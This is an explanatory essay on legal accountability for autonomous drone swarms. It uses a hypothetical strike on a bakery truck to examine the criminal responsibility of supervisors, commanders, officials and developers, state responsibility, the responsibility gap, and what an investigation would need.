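The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the position Russia set out at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how, and it sees no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions. China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a next step acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether that should lead to a treaty. Türkiye opposes using the group's work as the basis for binding rules.

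Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that another round of discussion would resolve nothing. It also complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. More than 70 states had backed the text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of them among the convention's 128 parties, just over half. But the parties take such decisions by consensus, so a majority can't impose a treaty on the rest.

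Campaign groups regard the September text as a minimum to build on. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks but was a good enough foundation for negotiations. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog made the case for that ban again in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published less than two weeks after the conference. Such a ban would be easier to apply to groups than limits on time, area or number, because it would forbid every robot from targeting people, however the robots are counted.

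## Who is responsible when a group of robots does unlawful harm?

Suppose a drone strikes a bakery's delivery truck during the search for the rocket launcher. As in the first version of that mission, one supervisor watches all twelve drones and can only veto an engagement. In this case, the supervisor has 20 seconds to do so.

At 14:30:00, Scout 3 labels the truck "launcher". At 14:30:50, Scout 4, which started from a copy of Scout 3's label, reports a match. The display now shows the two identifications needed for an engagement and starts the countdown. The supervisor is ten seconds into handling a request from Scout 7 about another vehicle, and the request takes the usual 45 seconds. At 14:31:10, an armed drone circling nearby strikes the truck and kills the driver and a passer-by. The supervisor finishes Scout 7's request fifteen seconds later.

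The truck was a civilian object, so the strike was a mistake. Whether anyone also broke the law of armed conflict, or committed a crime, depends on what people did beforehand and what they knew.

### The supervisor

A war crime is a serious violation of the law of armed conflict for which a court can punish an individual. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) write in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a court must establish human conduct, a serious violation, a guilty state of mind and a recognised way of taking part, such as committing the crime or ordering it.

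The main obstacle is the supervisor's state of mind. Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur. The supervisor had neither intent nor knowledge, because they didn't know that the group was about to strike the truck.

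The supervisor also did nothing, and the law on omissions is unclear. Additional Protocol I obliges states to repress grave breaches, its most serious violations, even when they result from a failure to act. The ICRC compares this to killing someone by withholding food. But the Rome Statute's negotiators could not agree on a general rule about omissions. Bo and colleagues consider it unsettled whether a person can commit a war crime by failing to stop an autonomous weapon.

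The answer changes if the supervisor saw the bakery's name on the truck and deliberately let the countdown run. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, accepts that someone with a duty to stop a weapon could then be guilty as a perpetrator.

A harder case is a supervisor who thinks the truck may well be civilian and lets the countdown run anyway. Lawyers call this recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia both treated recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Many scholars read article 30 of the Rome Statute as excluding recklessness. The same supervisor could therefore be guilty in a national court that applies the protocol's standard but not at the International Criminal Court.

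A supervisor who should have noticed the countdown but did not is at most negligent, which is not enough for a war crime under either treaty. Under national law, some states criminalise certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others use disciplinary measures. Even negligence would be hard to show here, because the supervisor was answering Scout 7, as the job required.

### The mission commander

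The mission commander launched the group and accepted that one person would both answer requests and watch for bad engagements. Coco describes a general who uses an autonomous weapon in a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and the weapon then destroys a school. Coco thinks the general could be guilty as a perpetrator if recklessness is enough. The commander would be in a similar position if they had read reports that the scouts mistook delivery trucks for launchers and confirmed each other's mistakes.

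Under article 30, the commander must have been aware that the strike would hit civilians, not just that it might. If one engagement in 20 hits the wrong vehicle, a commander who permits a single engagement expects it to hit the right one. Over 100 engagements, however, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 99.4 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), so a commander who permits that many can be practically certain of a mistake. Practical certainty can count as intent, but courts usually ask what the person knew about the attack on trial. A court is unlikely to add up the risk over months of missions to convict someone of one strike.

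Commanders can also be held responsible for crimes that other people commit. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* defines command responsibility as the responsibility of a superior who does nothing to prevent or punish subordinates' war crimes. Under article 86 of Additional Protocol I (1977), the fact that a subordinate committed a breach does not excuse superiors who knew of it, or had information that should have alerted them, and failed to take feasible measures. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent grave breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures.

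That standard is much lower than intent and knowledge, which would make it easier to hold commanders responsible for autonomous weapons, but command responsibility also requires a crime by a subordinate. In this case the supervisor committed none, and a drone cannot commit one because it cannot have a guilty state of mind. The commander is therefore not liable under this doctrine.

Bo and colleagues describe the view of some scholars who would extend command responsibility to autonomous weapons by analogy. On this view, a commander who can constantly monitor a weapon, correct its instructions and abort its mission has effective control over it. Such a commander could be negligent for not installing an available update that makes the weapon more accurate. The analogy describes careful command well but is a weak basis for a conviction, because a commander can ground a drone but can't punish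 it, and Coco considers control over a weapon different in kind from control over people.

The doctrine would apply without analogy if the supervisor had repeatedly and knowingly let the drones strike civilian vehicles, and the commander had read the logs and left the supervisor in charge.

### The official and the developer

An official who approved the system based on tests of one drone at a time would usually not be liable under Article 28 of the Rome Statute. The article also covers superiors outside the military chain of command, but only if they had effective authority over the subordinates who committed the crimes, and either knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. An official who approves weapons usually has no authority over the people who later use them.

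The developer wrote the rule that counted Scout 4's match as a second identification. Hassan and Osman argue in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility* that people who provide the means for such crimes are highly likely to be criminally responsible under article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute.

This overstates what the statute covers. It covers providing the means for a crime, but only by someone who acts "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and the developer's purpose was to find launchers. Customary law may require only knowledge that one is assisting a crime, but the developer didn't know that either. Coco adds that assistance is punishable only if someone commits the crime, and nobody in this case did.

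Another difficulty is that a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and the developer may have written the rule years before the war. An update written during the fighting would be easier to connect to the conflict.

Each of these people can argue that somebody else was responsible. The supervisor relied on two identifications that looked independent. The commander relied on the official's approval, the official relied on the developer's tests, and the developer assumed that a supervisor would have time to catch mistakes. According to Bo and colleagues, users of a weapon may generally assume that the people involved at earlier stages acted in good faith. When everyone assumes this, a fault that isn't clearly part of any one person's job can go unexamined.

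### The state

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in 2001, and lawyers widely accept them as customary law. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches its obligations. The supervisor, the commander and the official all act for the state. A private developer's conduct is attributable to the state only in certain cases, such as when the developer works under the state's direction or control. But if the state is a party to the protocol and fails to review the weapon properly, that failure is itself a breach by the state. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the statute's rules on individual responsibility do not affect state responsibility.

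States disagree about whether an accident breaches the law of armed conflict. The United States has argued that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation. Switzerland has argued that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm, including when a malfunction causes them.

In the worked case, that dispute matters less than it seems. Scout 3's software made a mistake, but the rest of the system copied the label, counted the match and struck when nobody objected, as people had designed it to do. If it was feasible to require an independent second look, or to give the veto to someone with no other work, the state probably breached its duty to take precautions in attack, even if no one person was at fault.

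A state responsible for a breach must stop it if it is continuing, offer guarantees against repetition if circumstances require them, and make full reparation. But under the commission's rules, mainly other states invoke this responsibility, so the driver's family may need a government to take up their case. A state can also pay compensation voluntarily, without admitting a breach.

### Spider's Web and the drone swarms of Ukraine

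In Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine launched roughly 100 drones at Russian airbases on 1 June 2025. The drones struck together, but each reportedly had its own pilot. Burak Oktenli uses the operation as a contrast in *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, July 2026). If one of the drones had hit a baker's truck, investigators could have started with its pilot and the last seconds of steering, though they would still have had to question the planners.

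Oktenli argues that responsibility in a true swarm depends on the rule by which the drones combine their individual readings into one action. If every drone must meet its own targeting threshold, he thinks accountability is fairly easy to trace, because explicit human confirmations are on record. If an operation succeeds whenever enough drones get through, responsibility spreads across the group, and no single drone's record shows whether the operation was lawful. If one drone leads and the rest follow, the decision is easy to locate, but every follower repeats the leader's errors. An inquiry must then ask whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the followers would do.

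The bakery strike exposes a weakness in this scheme. Both scouts met their thresholds, but their measurements weren't independent and no human confirmed them. Because meeting a threshold is just a measurement, the chain of responsibility is clear only if a person must also approve the result.

Engineers fix the combining rule before the swarm flies, so a commander "cannot retroactively locate a human decision that the architecture never required", as Oktenli puts it. This is true of the rule for counting matches but less true of the veto, because the same drones can often run with a person approving each engagement instead. When they can, somebody chose the veto for that mission, and an inquiry can ask who chose it and why.

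Oktenli concludes that the law doesn't need rewriting, but that lawyers should apply it earlier. Before a swarm flies, reviewers should be able to say where humans exercise judgement in each of its modes. This would probably have helped the baker, because a reviewer who had to describe the human judgement behind "two identifications" would have found none.

The article relies on other organisations' descriptions of how Ukrainian and Russian groups work, and does not investigate an unlawful strike. It supports the claim that design affects who can be held responsible for a strike, but it provides no basis for estimating how often nobody can be held responsible.

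### Is there a responsibility gap?

Critics of autonomous weapons fear a responsibility gap, in which a weapon does serious wrong and no person is guilty. Coco uses the term "hard AI crime" for harm that nobody can trace to a person's wrongful act. A few scholars have considered punishing the machine, but Coco rejects this because software has no guilty mind and cannot experience punishment.

The usual answer is that the people who deploy a weapon remain responsible for it. States discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to machines. Some lawyers add that people decide how a weapon functions, so its autonomy does not break the chain of causation between their decisions and the harm.

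In the worked case that causal chain is intact, since the driver would have lived if the commander had not launched the group. But causing a death is not a war crime without the required state of mind. The reply shows that the state can be responsible and that superiors can examine and discipline the commander, but not that any of the four individuals committed a crime. On these facts, probably none did.

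There is therefore a gap in criminal punishment, though not in every form of responsibility. The gap also exists without robots, since a gunner who honestly mistakes a bakery truck for a launcher commits no war crime either. But the gunner looked at the truck and can explain what they saw, and a court can judge whether the explanation is honest. In the robot case, nobody looked at the truck, and the same software may repeat the error on every mission.

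However, a commander who reads a report on the strike and then launches the same group unchanged can no longer claim to be unaware of the risk. The gap in responsibility is widest for the first death and should narrow afterwards, provided that somebody investigates and the findings reach the people who decide on the next launch.

Coco suggests that states could consider lowering the standard to negligence, at least for those who design or use AI without enough caution. Another proposal is strict liability, or responsibility without fault, for AI attacks so hazardous that reasonable care can't remove the danger. A negligence standard would cover a commander who ignored an obvious staffing problem. Under strict liability, someone who had done everything right could go to prison, so strict liability seems better suited to compensation paid by the state.

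### The moral crumple zone

A responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame, but an institution may also blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which someone with limited control over an automated system was held responsible. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France aircraft and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

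The supervisor of the twelve drones is an obvious candidate for responsibility. The log would show that a veto was available for 20 seconds and that the supervisor didn't use it. On paper, that was enough time, since a supervisor as fast as the one in the air-defence example, with nothing else to do, would have stopped the strike with a second to spare. The supervisor's omission is also the last human contribution before the deaths and the easiest to document, whereas the rule for counting matches may be a line in a design file several years old.

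A criminal court would probably not convict the supervisor, for the reasons above. The supervisor is more likely to be blamed in a disciplinary hearing or in the press, where carelessness is enough. An army that dismissed them could send out the same drones under someone new, who would have the same 20 seconds to act.

Supervisors sometimes deserve blame, as one who had muted the alarm to watch a film would. To help judge fault, investigators could replay the mission to other trained supervisors at the same workload, without telling them what to expect. If nine out of ten also missed the countdown, a different supervisor would probably not have saved the driver either, and the inquiry should look at whoever set the workload. If only one in ten missed it, the original supervisor's failure would need more explanation.

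### What an inquiry would need

Investigators would have to reconstruct about a minute of activity across twelve drones and a control station:

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who held authority over each robot, and when | Who could veto the strike | Whether that person had time |
| The supervisor's screen, second by second | That it showed two identifications and a countdown | Whether the supervisor saw or understood them |
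| Every message each robot sent and received | That Scout 4 started from Scout 3's label | What was really in the truck |
| Software versions, settings and test reports | Which rule led to the engagement, and who approved it | Why Scout 3's image software chose "launcher" |
| When each order left and arrived | Whether a veto came too late or got lost | Whether a faster link would have changed the decision |

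The records from different machines must also share a clock. Suppose the supervisor sent a veto at 14:31:08 and the drone's log put the strike at 14:31:10. The veto would seem to have had two seconds to arrive. But if the drone's clock was three seconds fast, the strike came at 14:31:07, before the supervisor sent the veto. Investigators who trusted both clocks would look for a nonexistent radio fault.

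A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own log, so it has to transmit the important entries before the strike. If the link is poor, entries from the moments when the supervisor had least control are the most likely to be missing.

Good records could make some investigations easier than those of ordinary attacks. Bo and colleagues report that Britain and the United States expect automatic recording to help, and that some experts want a "glass box" that shows what a system did and on what basis. Oktenli would record when sensors disagreed, what probability the system assigned to its answer and whether that answer switched back and forth. For Scout 4, the most useful entry would be its classification from its own camera before it read the shared label, but the log can include this only if the software made that classification separately.

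A complete and unaltered log can still be inaccurate. Oktenli gives the example of an enemy who corrupts a swarm's picture of its surroundings over several weeks. The drones' records would agree with each other, and their probabilities would look orderly, so investigators would need outside evidence, such as wreckage, witnesses or images from another source. In the bakery truck case, a photograph of the load might quickly show that all twelve matching logs were wrong.

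A log cannot prove what a person intended. An unused veto looks the same in the log whether the supervisor was busy, trusted the identification or wanted the truck destroyed. Investigators have to combine the log with interviews, training records, earlier warnings and the supervisor's other actions at the time.

Investigators also need access to records. States usually investigate their own forces and do not have to publish how they did it. Outside investigators depend on the state's willingness to share its records, unless a binding decision of the UN Security Council gives them authority. The driver's family may therefore never learn that the second identification was a copy of the first.
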